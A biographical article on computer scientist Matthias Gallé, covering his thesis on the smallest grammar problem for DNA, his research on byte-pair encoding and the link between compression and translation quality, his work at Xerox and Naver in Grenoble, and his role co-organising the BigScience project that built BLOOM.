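# Matthias Gallé: career and research, from formal grammars to language models at Cohere

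## Education and doctoral work on the smallest grammar problem, 2004–2011

Matthias Gallé is a computer scientist who earned a doctorate in Rennes, France, on finding structure in DNA. Gallé then spent more than eleven years at an industrial research laboratory near Grenoble, which the Korean internet company Naver acquired from Xerox in 2017. Towards the end of that period, Gallé also co-chaired the organising group of BigScience, the open collaboration that built the language model BLOOM. In 2022 Gallé joined Cohere, which develops language models.

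A language model is a program trained on text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it generate text. Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are often fragments of words. A context-free grammar is a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a sequence of symbols. Gallé's doctoral work used such rules to write a single long sequence compactly.

| Years | Institution | Post |
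|---|---|---|
| 2004–2007 | Universidad Nacional de Córdoba, Argentina | Teaching assistant |
| 2007–2010 | INRIA, Rennes | Intern from May 2007, doctoral student from November 2007 |
| 2011–2017 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Research scientist; manager and senior scientist from December 2014 |
| 2017–2022 | Naver Labs Europe (the same laboratory) | Team leader and senior scientist; head of "AI For Our Digital World" from September 2020 |
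| From September 2022 | Cohere | Manager, machine learning |

These dates come from an unsigned online profile, The Org's *Matthias Gallé*. Other records support parts of the profile. A 2017 speaker biography, Rakuten Technology Conference's *Matthias Galle*, describes Gallé as leading the language-processing team at Naver Labs Europe, and Gallé's papers from the doctoral years list the address of INRIA, the French national institute for computer science.

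### Education and thesis

Gallé grew up in Germany and studied in Argentina, according to the Rakuten Technology Conference biography, and earned a *licenciado* in computer science from the Universidad Nacional de Córdoba. According to The Org, Gallé also studied briefly at the Universidade Estadual de Campinas, in Brazil, in 2006, and worked as a junior developer in Córdoba on Harmony, a freely licensed version of the Java programming language. An internship at INRIA in 2007 led straight into the doctorate.

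Gallé defended the thesis, *Searching for Compact Hierarchical Structures in DNA by means of the Smallest Grammar Problem*, in Rennes on 15 February 2011, according to *Dates clés et règlement*, the prize page of the French Association for Artificial Intelligence (AFIA). The supervisors were François Coste and Jacques Nicolas of INRIA and Gabriel Infante-Lopez, a professor in Córdoba. The Org dates the doctorate to 2010, which is probably when the doctoral post ended, since by its dates Gallé started at Xerox six weeks before the defence. The Org also gives the field as bioinformatics, while the Rakuten biography gives it as theoretical computer science. Both descriptions fit, because the thesis used formal language theory to study DNA.

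The Rakuten biography also credits the thesis with an award from AFIA, the French artificial intelligence association. AFIA named Gallé joint runner-up with Rodolphe Jenatton, behind Odalric-Ambrym Maillard. This was the 2012 award, because AFIA considers doctorates from the preceding calendar year and *AFIA Thesis Award 2015* (2015), a notice from the Lille laboratory CRIStAL, dates Maillard's first place to 2012.

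### A grammar for a single string

Biologists have long described DNA in the language of linguistics: cells "transcribe" it and "translate" it. Carrascosa, Coste, Gallé and Infante-Lopez (2012) made this metaphor a research programme in *Searching for Smallest Grammars on Large Sequences and Application to DNA*. Rafael Carrascosa and Infante-Lopez worked in Córdoba, while Coste and Gallé, the corresponding author, worked in Rennes. Nobody has a reliable definition of a word, a sentence or a punctuation mark in DNA, so the group relied on Occam's razor. They looked for the smallest grammar that produces the sequence and assumed that its rules would correspond to real units. Their own experiments later cast doubt on that assumption.

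The smallest grammar problem is to find, for a given string, the smallest context-free grammar that generates that string and no other. Such a grammar never has two rules for the same symbol and is never recursive, so each rule works as an abbreviation.

A string can have more than one smallest grammar. For example, the grammars {S → AAAA, A → abc} and {S → BB, B → AA, A → abc} both generate abcabcabcabc. If size means the total length of the right-hand sides, both have size 7 (4 + 3 and 2 + 2 + 3). No smaller grammar exists, because six symbols on the right-hand sides can produce at most nine letters. The first grammar divides the string into four equal pieces, while the second divides it into two halves that each have two parts.

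Carrascosa, Coste, Gallé and Infante-Lopez count slightly differently. They add one symbol for each rule, to mark where it ends:

$$|G| = \sum_{A \to \alpha} (|\alpha| + 1)$$

Under this convention the first grammar has size 9 and the second has size 10, so they are no longer tied. But two grammars for the shorter string abcabc are tied: the single rule S → abcabc has size 7, and so does {S → AA, A → abc}. Size therefore gives no reason to prefer the grammar that treats abc as a word over the one that contains no words.

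Finding a smallest grammar is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the string's length unless P = NP. Casel, Fernau and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *On the Complexity of the Smallest Grammar Problem over Fixed Alphabets* that for years the proof had applied only to alphabets that grow without limit, which no real text has. They proved that the problem stays hard for a fixed alphabet of 17 letters or more, under either way of counting size. Their proof does not cover DNA, the case that interested Gallé, because DNA has only four letters.

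The algorithms with the best theoretical guarantees produce a grammar within a logarithmic factor of the smallest. Carrascosa and colleagues showed how weak this guarantee is on the Canterbury corpus, a standard collection of files for testing compression programs. For every file but one, a "grammar" that writes out the whole file as one rule is already within a factor of log *n* of the smallest, where *n* is the file's length.

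### Choosing the words, then parsing with them

Practical programs are greedy. They start from one rule that holds the whole string, pick a repeated word, replace all its occurrences with a new symbol, add a rule for that symbol, and go on until the grammar stops shrinking. They differ in how they pick the word. Some take the longest repeat. Others take the most frequent one, and when the candidates are only pairs of adjacent symbols this is close to byte-pair encoding, a common way of choosing tokens that Gallé studied later in Grenoble. A further option is to take the word that shrinks the grammar most. A word of length ℓ that occurs *k* times saves

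$$(k-1)(\ell-1) - 2$$

symbols. In abcabc, the word abc has *k* = 2 and ℓ = 3, and the saving is exactly zero, hence the tie.

In their 2011 defence slides for *Searching for Compact Hierarchical Structures in DNA*, Gallé, Coste and Infante-López applied the longest-first rule to the woodchuck tongue-twister. The longest repeat is " a woodchuck c", which splits off the first letter of "chuck" in one place and of "could" in the other. Carrascosa and colleagues found that, on a standard set of eleven DNA sequences, longest-first grammars were on average 55% bigger than those from the most-compressive rule, while most-frequent grammars were only about 3% bigger.

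All these programs replace every occurrence of a word they choose and never reconsider the choice. Gallé and colleagues built a string for which no greedy program of this kind can find the smallest grammar, whatever its scoring rule. The string contains the runs xaxbxcx and xbxaxcx, among others, and the useful words are xax, xbx and xcx. Replacing xax helps shorten the first run, but in the second run xax shares an x with each neighbour, so replacing it breaks up both xbx and xcx and leaves five symbols instead of three. The smallest grammar therefore replaces xax in some places but not in others.

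Carrascosa, Coste and colleagues responded in *The Smallest Grammar Problem as Constituents Choice and Minimal Grammar Parsing* (2011) by separating the choice of which words get a rule from the choice of where to use each word. The greedy programs make both choices at once. Gallé was again the third of the same four authors.

The second decision has an exact and fairly cheap solution. Suppose the string is abcd and the available words are ab and bcd. A program that reads from left to right takes ab as soon as it sees it and ends with ab·c·d, three symbols. The best parse is a·bcd, two symbols. To find it, put a point before, between and after the letters, draw an arrow across each letter and across each occurrence of a word, and look for the path from start to end with the fewest arrows. The method then does the same inside the words, since a long word may contain a shorter one. For the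 string ababbababbabaabbabaa with the words abbaba and bab, the result is

- S → a N₂ N₂ N₁ N₁ a
- N₁ → a b N₂ a
- N₂ → b a b

which has size 16, against 21 for the string written out in full. The running time grows at worst with the cube of the length.

All the remaining difficulty is in choosing the words. Any set of repeated words is a candidate, so the number of candidates doubles with each additional repeat. Gallé and his coauthors proved that optimal parsing with at least one of these sets produces a smallest grammar. They searched for a good set by hill-climbing. Their program adds whichever word shrinks the grammar most until no addition helps, then removes words in the same way, and alternates between the two.

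The gains were modest. Carrascosa and colleagues reported grammars up to 10% smaller in some cases on a classical benchmark. On the eleven DNA sequences, which are about 39,000 to 229,000 letters long, the hill-climbing search beat the most-compressive greedy program by 7% to 10.4%, and by 9.2% on average. The search was also extremely slow, and they stopped it after four weeks on two of the sequences.

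In their 2012 paper, Carrascosa and colleagues presented a method fast enough for whole genomes. They first reduced the number of candidate words. If bcd always appears inside abcde, for example, there is little point in considering it separately. They therefore kept only "maximal" repeats, which are those that do not always appear inside the same longer word. This reduces the number of candidates from the order of *n*² to the order of *n*, where *n* is the length of the sequence, and barely changes the size of the resulting grammars. They also ran the slow step, optimal parsing, less often. Their program runs the greedy method to the end, parses optimally once with the words it found, removes rules that no longer make the grammar smaller, and repeats the cycle until nothing improves.

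On the eleven benchmark sequences, this produced grammars 4.2% smaller than the greedy program's but took 27% more time. The advantage grew on longer sequences. The grammar for the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, which is 4.6 million letters long, had about 741,000 symbols, 8.8% fewer than the greedy result. For chromosome 4 of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, which is 18.6 million letters long, the grammar was 9.9% smaller.

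### Reading structure off a small grammar

Carrascosa and colleagues argued that reducing a grammar's size by a few per cent, though barely worthwhile for file compression, mattered because a small change in size can come with a large change in structure. A grammar puts a pair of brackets around every stretch of a string that a rule covers. To measure the change in structure, they compared the brackets from the greedy grammar with those from their improved one on the DNA benchmark, and found that only about 56% agreed. Almost all the brackets that differed also crossed a bracket in the other grammar, so the two analyses contradicted each other and could not be merged into a finer one.

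The comparison shows that a better search matters if the goal is to find structure. It also means that a biological pattern inferred from one small grammar may be an artifact of the search, since neither grammar compared is known to be the smallest.

The problem would remain even at the true minimum. Gallé and colleagues proved that the number of equally good sets of words can be exponential, and that even one fixed set can allow exponentially many smallest parses. For example, with the words ab and ba, the string aba can be parsed as ab·a or a·ba, both two symbols long. They also sampled pairs of smallest parses of *Alice in Wonderland*, all built from the same words, and found that the brackets agreed to about 78%. This is much higher than 56% and suggests that a good part of the structure is stable once the words are fixed. Very short words seemed to cause most of the ambiguity.

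Agreement between grammars doesn't show that they are correct. Nobody has the correct brackets for DNA, but linguists have bracketed English sentences by hand in a collection called the Penn Treebank. The appendix to the defence slides reports a comparison with those brackets, on sentences of up to ten words with each word reduced to its part of speech. About 39% of the most-compressive program's brackets were correct, and it recovered 30% of the linguists' brackets. A baseline that ignores the words and always nests to the right scored 47% and 43%. The test used English rather than DNA, and the greedy program rather than the improved one, but the result is still poor support for the idea that the smallest description finds the real units.

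In his closing slides, Gallé wrote that the smallest grammar problem "overfits by design", because the grammar must reproduce one sequence exactly and cannot describe any other. He argued that "To learn you have to forget", and made a first attempt at this by allowing rules to contain a joker symbol that matches any letter. One pattern could then cover both "would" and "could", with the exceptions stored separately. This suits DNA, where mutations leave many near-copies and fewer exact ones.

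The program with jokers compressed DNA better than four earlier grammar-based DNA compressors on every benchmark sequence for which Gallé and colleagues had figures to compare. Stored naively, DNA takes two bits per letter, and many compressors do little better. On a stretch of human growth hormone genes, the program needed 1.18 bits per letter, while the best of the four needed 1.49. DNALight, a specialised compressor, beat the program on all eleven sequences and needed 0.97 bits per letter on the growth hormone sequence.

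## Research and management in Grenoble at Xerox and Naver, 2011–2022

At the Xerox Research Centre Europe, Gallé moved from research on DNA to research on documents. Gallé became a manager there at the end of 2014 and stayed when Naver bought the laboratory. NAVER LABS Europe's *Experience Design*, on Naver's site, still reproduces an article from a series that Xerox researchers wrote for the laboratory's twentieth anniversary.

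Naver described Gallé's later posts inconsistently. NAVER LABS Europe billed him as its "NLP [natural language processing] research lead" for a conference in July 2020, but a March 2021 podcast introduction from the laboratory called him "lab manager" and head of the whole European laboratory. The Org lists him as head of "AI For Our Digital World" at that time. That title is probably more accurate, since it sounds like one division of a laboratory that also worked on robots and computer vision. NAVER LABS (2020) reported that the laboratory had about 110 researchers from 26 countries.

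### Repeats in documents

At Xerox, Gallé continued his thesis work on repeats, which are substrings that occur more than once. *The bag-of-repeats representation of documents* (2013) uses repeats to describe documents for programs that sort or group them. The simplest description counts words and loses their order. Counting every sequence of two or three words keeps some of the order but produces an enormous number of features, most of them useless. Gallé instead counted repeats of any length. The most useful were "largest-maximal" repeats, which occur at least once outside any other repeat. They did as well as the larger class of maximal repeats, or better, with a fraction of the features.

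With Matías Tealdi, Gallé then asked how much of a text a reader can recover from the counts of its n-grams, or sequences of *n* words. This matters when someone publishes the counts because they aren't allowed to publish the text. For example, the six two-word sequences in "red and green and blue and white" also fit "red and blue and green and white", so the order of green and blue is lost, but "and green and" must occur in either case. *Reconstructing Textual Documents from n-grams* (2015) gave rules for finding the longest stretches that must appear in any text with the same counts. Gallé and Tealdi found that deleting the rare n-grams did little to prevent reconstruction, while adding well-chosen false ones made it much harder and only slightly worsened a language model built from the counts.

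Xerox patented some of this work. Patent Leaderboard, a site that ranks inventors, lists Gallé as an inventor on three patents from 2016. One, with Tealdi, covers computing repeats incrementally, and another, with Jean-Michel Renders, covers extracting motifs from electronic documents.

Gallé also worked on talking robots around the time of the sale, and was first author of two papers on them in 2017. One dealt with conversational fillers, the small signals that keep a dialogue going while the robot prepares its answer. In a post for the laboratory's site that December, Gallé argued that social robots, with or without a talking head, need a wide range of topics to keep people using them. According to the summary on NAVER LABS Europe's *Blog*, the proposed remedy was dialogue toolkits for non-experts.

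### Why byte-pair encoding works

Gallé returned to the smallest grammar problem in a paper about machine translation, *Investigating the Effectiveness of BPE* (2019). A translation program needs a fixed set of symbols. If the symbols are whole words, the program needs hundreds of thousands of them and still fails on any word outside the set. Single characters avoid both problems but make the sequences long and require up to eight times as much computation. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is the usual compromise. It starts from characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Gallé called BPE a de facto standard and knew of no study of why it worked.

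BPE is one of the greedy ways to build a small grammar. In the string abcabcabcabc, the pairs ab and bc both occur four times. Suppose the program breaks the tie in favour of ab. The second merge joins ab to c, which leaves four copies of abc, and the third joins two of those copies:

- S → N₃ N₃
- N₃ → N₂ N₂
- N₂ → N₁ c
- N₁ → a b

The right-hand sides have eight symbols in total, one more than in the smallest grammar. BPE uses the extra symbol because each merge joins exactly two symbols, so it needs a separate rule for ab, even though ab occurs in this string only as part of abc.

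For translation, Gallé ignored the size of the rules and counted only the tokens in the finished text. He hypothesized that, of two vocabularies of the same size, the one that covers a sentence with fewer tokens gives the better translation. The sizes must match because a larger vocabulary can easily shorten the text, but each token then takes more information to specify.

Goldman, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Tokenization*, later gave a theoretical reason to expect this. Imagine the crudest possible language model, one that gives every token in a vocabulary *V* the same probability. A text of *m* tokens then has the probability

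$$P = |V|^{-m}$$

If the vocabulary size is fixed, the only way to make the text more probable is to reduce *m*, so a tokenizer that compresses well is already a rough language model.

To vary the number of tokens, Gallé compared BPE with four other ways of filling the vocabulary:

- IRRMGP, which Gallé and coauthors had used on DNA, alternates greedy replacement with optimal parsing.
- MAXLEN always takes the longest repeat.
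- SEQUITUR builds a grammar while it reads the text from left to right. Gallé kept the tokens that its grammar used most.
- RANDOM picks repeats at random.

Each vocabulary had 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. Gallé trained two kinds of translation model, one that processes a local stretch of the sentence (ConvS2S) and one that processes all of it (the Transformer). He trained them to translate in both directions between English and German, on about 160,000 sentences from TED talks, and between English and Japanese, on about 330,000 from Wikipedia. He averaged each result over five training runs and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100.

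Gallé reported a "strong correlation" between fewer tokens and higher BLEU scores, but gave no coefficient. Only IRRMGP compressed better than BPE, and the margin was small, so nearly all the variation comes from methods that compressed worse. The results are decent evidence that a vocabulary that compresses badly harms translation, but much weaker evidence that compressing better than BPE would help.

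Two other results in the paper count against the hypothesis. Optimal parsing, the fewest-tokens method from the doctoral work, gave worse translations than ordinary BPE. Gallé blamed brittleness, since a slight change in context can change the parse substantially, and switched to a greedy rule that applies the longest tokens first. Letting tokens run across the spaces between words made the sequences even shorter, but the BLEU scores fell. Gallé conceded that the settings, which favoured ordinary BPE, might explain the drop, but also suggested that some linguistic knowledge, such as where words end, may trump "this specific formalization of Occam's Razor", the principle that had guided the work on DNA.

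### Later tests of the compression claim

Goldman and colleagues tested the claim by deliberately making BPE worse. They built six tokenizers, using a million documents, a thousand, a hundred, ten, one and none. The last splits text into single characters. They trained English language models of three sizes with each tokenizer. On the tasks that required writing text, quality closely followed compression. For the largest model, with a billion parameters, the score for writing questions about a passage fell from 33.1 with the best tokenizer to 24.9 with single characters, which needed more than four times as many tokens.

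Almost all of that loss came from the worst tokenizers. The one built from a hundred documents used 12% more tokens than the best and still scored 33.0. Some tokenizers built from few documents could not fill their vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so vocabulary size varied in this comparison, unlike in Gallé's.

Craig Schmidt and colleagues tried the opposite in *Tokenization Is More Than Compression* (2024). Their tokenizer, PathPiece, uses the optimal parsing that Gallé had tried and dropped. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) reports that PathPiece compressed text more than BPE but produced worse models. Schmidt and colleagues released 54 models that differed only in their tokenizers and found no relationship between compression and performance. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) objected that all these models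 were English, so the finding may not hold for other languages.

PathPiece also differs from BPE in how it finds its vocabulary, which might explain its poor result. BPE builds tokens by merging, while PathPiece starts from a large vocabulary and prunes it. In *Objective vs. Search*, Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel (2026) tested merging and pruning with each of two goals: using few tokens, and making the text probable when each token's probability is its frequency. Two of the four combinations are the established methods BPE and UnigramLM, and they wrote programs for the other two. They scored the resulting language models in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to predict each byte of text, where lower is better. Merging beat pruning in nearly every setting, and the goal mattered less.

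Their figures also allow a direct check of Gallé's hypothesis. These are the results for English models with 500 million parameters, with the methods in order of token count:

| Vocabulary | Method | Tokens in test texts (millions) | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Pruning for few tokens | 59.3 | 0.8441 |
| 8,000 | Merging for few tokens (BPE) | 59.6 | 0.8435 |
| 8,000 | Merging for probability | 61.2 | 0.8420 |
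| 8,000 | Pruning for probability (UnigramLM) | 68.4 | 0.8472 |
| 128,000 | Merging for few tokens (BPE) | 46.9 | 0.8210 |
| 128,000 | Merging for probability | 47.1 | 0.8207 |
| 128,000 | Pruning for few tokens | 50.3 | 0.8226 |
| 128,000 | Pruning for probability (UnigramLM) | 55.5 | 0.8283 |

UnigramLM needs by far the most tokens and gives the worst model at both vocabulary sizes, as Gallé's hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis fails where the token counts are close. With a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, the other three methods rank in the reverse of the predicted order. However, the differences are small, and each figure comes from a single training run.

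An identity that Yavuz and colleagues derived helps to explain the failure. If a model predicts each token from its frequency alone, the number of bits it needs for a whole text is

$$\text{bits} = m \times H$$

where *m* is the number of tokens and *H* is the entropy, the average number of bits per token. Reducing *m* helps only if *H* does not rise by as much. With 8,000 tokens, merging for probability needs 2.7% more tokens than BPE, but each token costs 4.1% fewer bits, so the total is lower. Token count is only one factor in the product, and it decides the outcome when the counts are far apart.

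*Tokenization and the Noiseless Channel* (Zouhar, Meister and colleagues, 2023) adopted Gallé's view of a tokenizer as a dictionary code. In a test on German-to-English translation, the kind of task Gallé had used, it found that how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary mattered more than token count. Text length in tokens had a correlation of only −0.32 with BLEU, while a measure based on Rényi entropy, which penalises vocabularies with very common or very rare tokens, reached 0.78.

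The broadest test so far, *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026), compared 29 measures, including compression, on 159 language models in nine languages. It found none that reliably predicted performance across tasks. The choice of tokenizer clearly mattered, since scores on a single benchmark differed by up to 46 percentage points within one set of 14 otherwise similar models. But the best measure had an overall correlation of just 0.27 with performance, and almost every measure was associated with better results on some tasks and worse results on others. *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025) likewise found no significant correlation between token count and performance on any of its tasks.

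Lopardo and colleagues warned that a test on a few tasks in one family of models will often find a correlation that does not carry over to others. Gallé's test, which used two language pairs and one task, is open to that objection. But Lopardo and colleagues did not test translation, none of their models had much more than two billion parameters, and many of the smaller ones scored near chance on several tasks. The hypothesis looks wrong as a general rule for choosing between good tokenizers, but it still holds for ruling out very bad ones. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* pointed out that compression is also useful regardless of quality, because shorter sequences reduce the compute needed to train and run a model.

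### Learning with less supervision

Much of the Grenoble team's other work dealt with a shortage of examples translated, labelled or summarised by hand. Gallé chose "learning with less supervision" as the main topic when presenting the team's research in July 2020. NAVER LABS Europe's *Natural Language Processing* gives a reason for the emphasis on translation: the laboratory, as the European branch of a Korean company, experienced the language barrier itself.

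A translation model for 20 languages has 380 possible directions, many of which lack a good collection of translated sentences. One remedy is the adapter, a small set of extra layers added to a trained model and trained for a particular purpose. Earlier adapters each served one pair of languages. In *Monolingual Adapters for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Jerin Philip, Alexandre Bérard, Gallé and Laurent Besacier made adapters for single languages instead. Users can combine the adapters for two languages even if the model has never seen translations between them. On such unseen pairs, the median gain was 2.77 BLEU points over a strong 20-language model trained on TED talks.

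Ahmet Üstün, Bérard, Besacier and Gallé extended the idea in 2021 to languages with no translated text. Their "denoising" adapters learn a language by repairing damaged sentences in it. The usual method, back-translation, has a model produce artificial translations to learn from, which takes a lot of computation and is hard to tune. The adapters matched back-translation's BLEU scores, and new languages could be added one at a time. Naver received a patent on the method in August 2025, according to Patent Leaderboard.

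The 2020 biomedical translation model was a response to the COVID-19 pandemic. Bérard, Zae Myung Kim, Vassilina Nikoulina, Eunjeong Lucy Park and Gallé, the last author, trained it on general and biomedical text, with tags marking the kind of text. It translated French, German, Italian, Korean and Spanish into English. Bérard and colleagues reported that it came close to the best systems of the time on news and biomedical text and beat the models then publicly available. They also released a Korean–English test set of 758 sentences about COVID-19.

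A language program trained on one kind of text usually does worse on another, and measuring the drop in performance normally means paying people to label new examples. In *To Annotate or Not?* (2019), Hady Elsahar and Gallé tried to predict this drop from unlabelled text, using three families of methods. The first measures how easily a classifier can tell the new text from the old. The second has the program label the new text, trains another program on those labels, and tests that second program on the original data. The third uses the program's confidence in its answers. At best, the prediction error was 2.15% for judging whether a text is positive or negative, and 0.89% for tagging parts of speech.

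Summarizing customer reviews posed a similar problem, since few human-written summaries of large sets of reviews exist for training. In 2019, Maximin Coavoux, Elsahar and Gallé built a system that turns reviews into points in a mathematical space, groups the points about the same aspect of a product, and writes sentences for each group. Elsahar, Coavoux, Jos Rozen and Gallé presented a simpler method in *Self-Supervised and Controlled Multi-Document Opinion Summarization* (2021). They treated one review as the summary of a set of similar reviews and trained a standard model to produce it from them. Because a real review contains details that the others lack, this training could teach a model to invent details. To counter this, they used control codes, extra inputs that steer the model towards relevant and coherent text.

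Two smaller projects aimed to save money or computing time. In 2021, Alexandre Duval, Thomas Lamson, Gaël de Léséleuc de Kérouara and Gallé adapted a language model to help writers who are stuck. It fills in a paragraph based on the text before and after it. The total cost was 150 dollars. In 2022, Maxat Tezekbayev, Nikoulina, Gallé and Zhenisbek Assylbekov worked on the last step of text generation. The standard formula, softmax, gives every token in the vocabulary some chance of being the next one, even if it makes no sense in context. An alternative, entmax, can rule tokens out but runs more slowly. Tezekbayev and colleagues proposed a replacement that also rules tokens out, runs as fast as softmax, and produces translations that are at least as good.

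In 2019 Gallé co-edited the proceedings of a workshop on deep learning and formal languages, the field of his thesis. In the July 2020 presentation he announced ALPS, a winter school on language processing in the French Alps. It took place in January 2021, and the organisers put all the keynote lectures online. The laboratory joined BigScience the same year.

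## Organising BigScience, 2021–2022

BigScience trained BLOOM on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. The project grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf, chief science officer of the AI company Hugging Face; Stéphane Requena of GENCI, the agency that provides France's national supercomputers; and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, the computing centre that runs Jean Zay. They discussed what a machine with nearly 2,700 GPUs, the chips used to train language models, could do for artificial intelligence. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the talks soon turned to training a model with about 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Gallé, by then at Cohere, was the fourth of that paper's seven authors.

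Companies trained most models of this size in private. VentureBeat (2022) reported, for example, that OpenAI had licensed GPT-3's source code exclusively to Microsoft. In BigScience's *Introduction*, the founders objected that even researchers who could use a private model had no access to its training data or to the versions saved during training, so they could not answer many questions about its biases and limits. They also objected that companies wasted energy by each training their own models, and that these models worked mainly in English. The founders took their alternative from particle physics, where thousands of scientists share instruments such as CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

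In February 2021 the group applied for five million hours of computing time, according to BigScience's *Short history*. French laboratories and companies joined first, and the project then opened to researchers abroad.

### How BigScience made decisions

Once it had more than 200 participants, BigScience took the form of a year-long research workshop, which the founders considered inclusive and flexible. In a document on its organisation, BigScience divided the powers as follows:

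| Body | Members | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Working groups | Participants with time and a relevant interest | Built the dataset, model and tools, and organised events |
| Scientific Steering Committee | Every participant, about 260 at the time | Gave non-binding advice |
| Public Infrastructure Steering Committee | Stakeholders in Jean Zay | Could veto uses of the machine, and the data that passed through it, by a two-thirds majority |
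| General chair | Thomas Wolf | Could ask working-group chairs to step down |

Only the infrastructure committee had a formal veto, which covered use of the supercomputer, not the research in general. The scientific committee consisted of everyone in the project, so it could not act as a separate check on the working groups.

Working groups did most of the work on BigScience. The project started with ten groups and ended with 30, because new participants could propose more. Some dealt with parts of the model, such as its architecture or its tokenizer. Others studied carbon emissions, biomedical text or the proving of mathematical theorems. Each group had at least one chair, who coordinated the other members and had to produce a bare-bones result if nobody else was active. This rule gave the project, which was run largely by volunteers, some protection against people losing interest. For the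 dataset groups, the fallback was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Groups decided by consensus, which Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis (2022) distinguished from unanimity in *Social Context of LLMs*. Participants kept talking until they had dealt with all major objections, but not everyone had to agree. Disputes between groups, such as those over the project's timetable, went to the groups' chairs and any other available members. In a few cases, the participants gave up on reaching agreement and asked another core organiser to decide.

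Akiki and colleagues wrote that the project put written communication first so that people in any time zone could take part. Most discussion happened on Hugging Face's Slack, a workplace messaging service, and in shared documents that all participants could read by default. The chairs also held a call every two weeks. Live meetings worked better for subtle points but were hard to schedule across continents.

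The ethical charter was meant to give all these groups common ground. Participants discussed it every two weeks for months and settled on five values: inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. Jernite and colleagues rejected utilitarianism and other Western traditions, which they saw as working towards a single definition of values, as a basis for the charter. Instead, they chose the Confucian idea of harmony, which lets different values coexist even when they conflict. The charter therefore does not rank its values, and working groups had to adapt them to their own problems.

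In its charter, BigScience gave any member who disagreed with a value the right to object. The organisers adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for ethical debates but, as Akiki and colleagues acknowledged, left less room to discuss individual points.

### Gallé's role

Gallé co-chaired the "Workshop organization" working group with Angela Fan of Meta AI and Suzana Ilić. The group was part of the similarly named "Organization Committee", which was BigScience's term for all the working groups together.

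The group had 16 members, including Wolf and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, according to BigScience's list of working groups. It defined the collaboration's structure, organised the live events, and ran communication tools such as the newsletter and forum. In the early months it also invited new members and talked to public and private providers of computing power.

Gallé's group had its clearest formal power over appointments. People usually volunteered as chairs, and existing chairs had a say on additions to their own group. Gallé's group voted on any choices that remained unsettled. Wolf could still ask people to withdraw or step down if they seemed to be contributing too little. The document warned volunteers to expect "a certain degree of arbitrariness".

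As a co-chair, Gallé had much more formal influence over how people worked together than over the model, because the organising group was not in charge of its design. Other groups helped to choose the languages, found and prepared the text, tested architectures and worked out the terms of release.

Gallé was also a member, though not a chair, of the privacy group, which studied the legal and technical protection of personal data. Its tasks included a hackathon on personal information and the treatment of such information in the final training data. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan et al., 2022) credits Gallé under tokenization, the subject of his 2019 paper on byte-pair encoding. That credit covers work on either BLOOM's tokenizer or a 2021 paper led by Sabrina Mielke, so it does not by itself show that Gallé worked on the tokenizer.

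The same paper lists Gallé among 35 "major contributors", defined as people without whom BLOOM would not have happened or who spent more than 20% of their time on BigScience. The names after the first are in random order, so Gallé's tenth place does not reflect how much he contributed.

### The closing workshop and BLOOM

BigScience held its closing event on 27 May 2022, in Dublin and online, alongside the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Gallé, Fan, Ilić and Wolf organised the event and chaired its programme. The call for papers, ACL's *Workshop on Challenges & Perspectives in Creating Large Language Models*, listed Gallé as the contact. Naver Labs Europe, where Gallé still worked, was a sponsor, according to its *ACL 2022* (2022).

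The afternoon began with an hour on BigScience, followed by short sessions on data governance, data, modelling, prompts and evaluation. The proceedings, *Challenges & Perspectives in Creating Large Language Models* (2022), contain twelve papers, some about other projects. One presents GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, and another estimates the carbon footprint of Noor, a large Arabic model. Gallé also moderated a recorded panel with Myle Ott, Connor Leahy and Shruti Bhosale, according to BigScience's *Workshop at ACL 2022* (2022).

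The project released BLOOM in July 2022, later than it had hoped. Max Ryabinin, who worked on the model's design, told VentureBeat that training becomes much less predictable above ten billion parameters, and that published papers often leave out how to deal with this. The team therefore planned trials at about 100 billion parameters to encounter as many of the problems as possible before the main run.

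BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and took three and a half months to train. BigScience trained it on ROOTS, a collection of 1.6 terabytes of text from 498 datasets, in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Twenty of the human languages were from sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, a press release from CNRS, the French national research organisation. BigScience published the model's architecture, the catalogue of its data and the log of its training. Anyone could download BLOOM, but its licence prohibited malicious uses.

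Le Scao and colleagues found BLOOM competitive with other models of the time on many benchmarks, and better after further training on a mixture of tasks. In a test relevant to the aim of serving more languages, they checked whether a simple classifier could identify grammatical features, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, from the model's internal state. On a scale from 0 to 1, BLOOM averaged 0.65 for Spanish but only 0.36 for Yoruba, below the 0.43 scored by random guessing. A version of BLOOM about a hundredth of the size did at least as well as the full model in 16 of the 17 languages tested. The results suggest that including a language in the training data was not enough for BLOOM to represent it well, although the test does not measure how well BLOOM writes Yoruba.

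### Who took part

More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience. Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work for 365 of them, or about 30%. More people were probably active, since someone who gave advice or helped run an event might leave no trace in a dataset or program.

Sources differ on how many countries the contributors came from. Akiki and colleagues mapped 308 of them to 38 countries of residence, with the largest group in the United States. GENCI (2022) later applied the 38-country figure to all 1,200 researchers, while the organisers of the closing workshop spoke of more than 60 countries. The smaller figure is better documented, but it describes only a quarter of those who registered.

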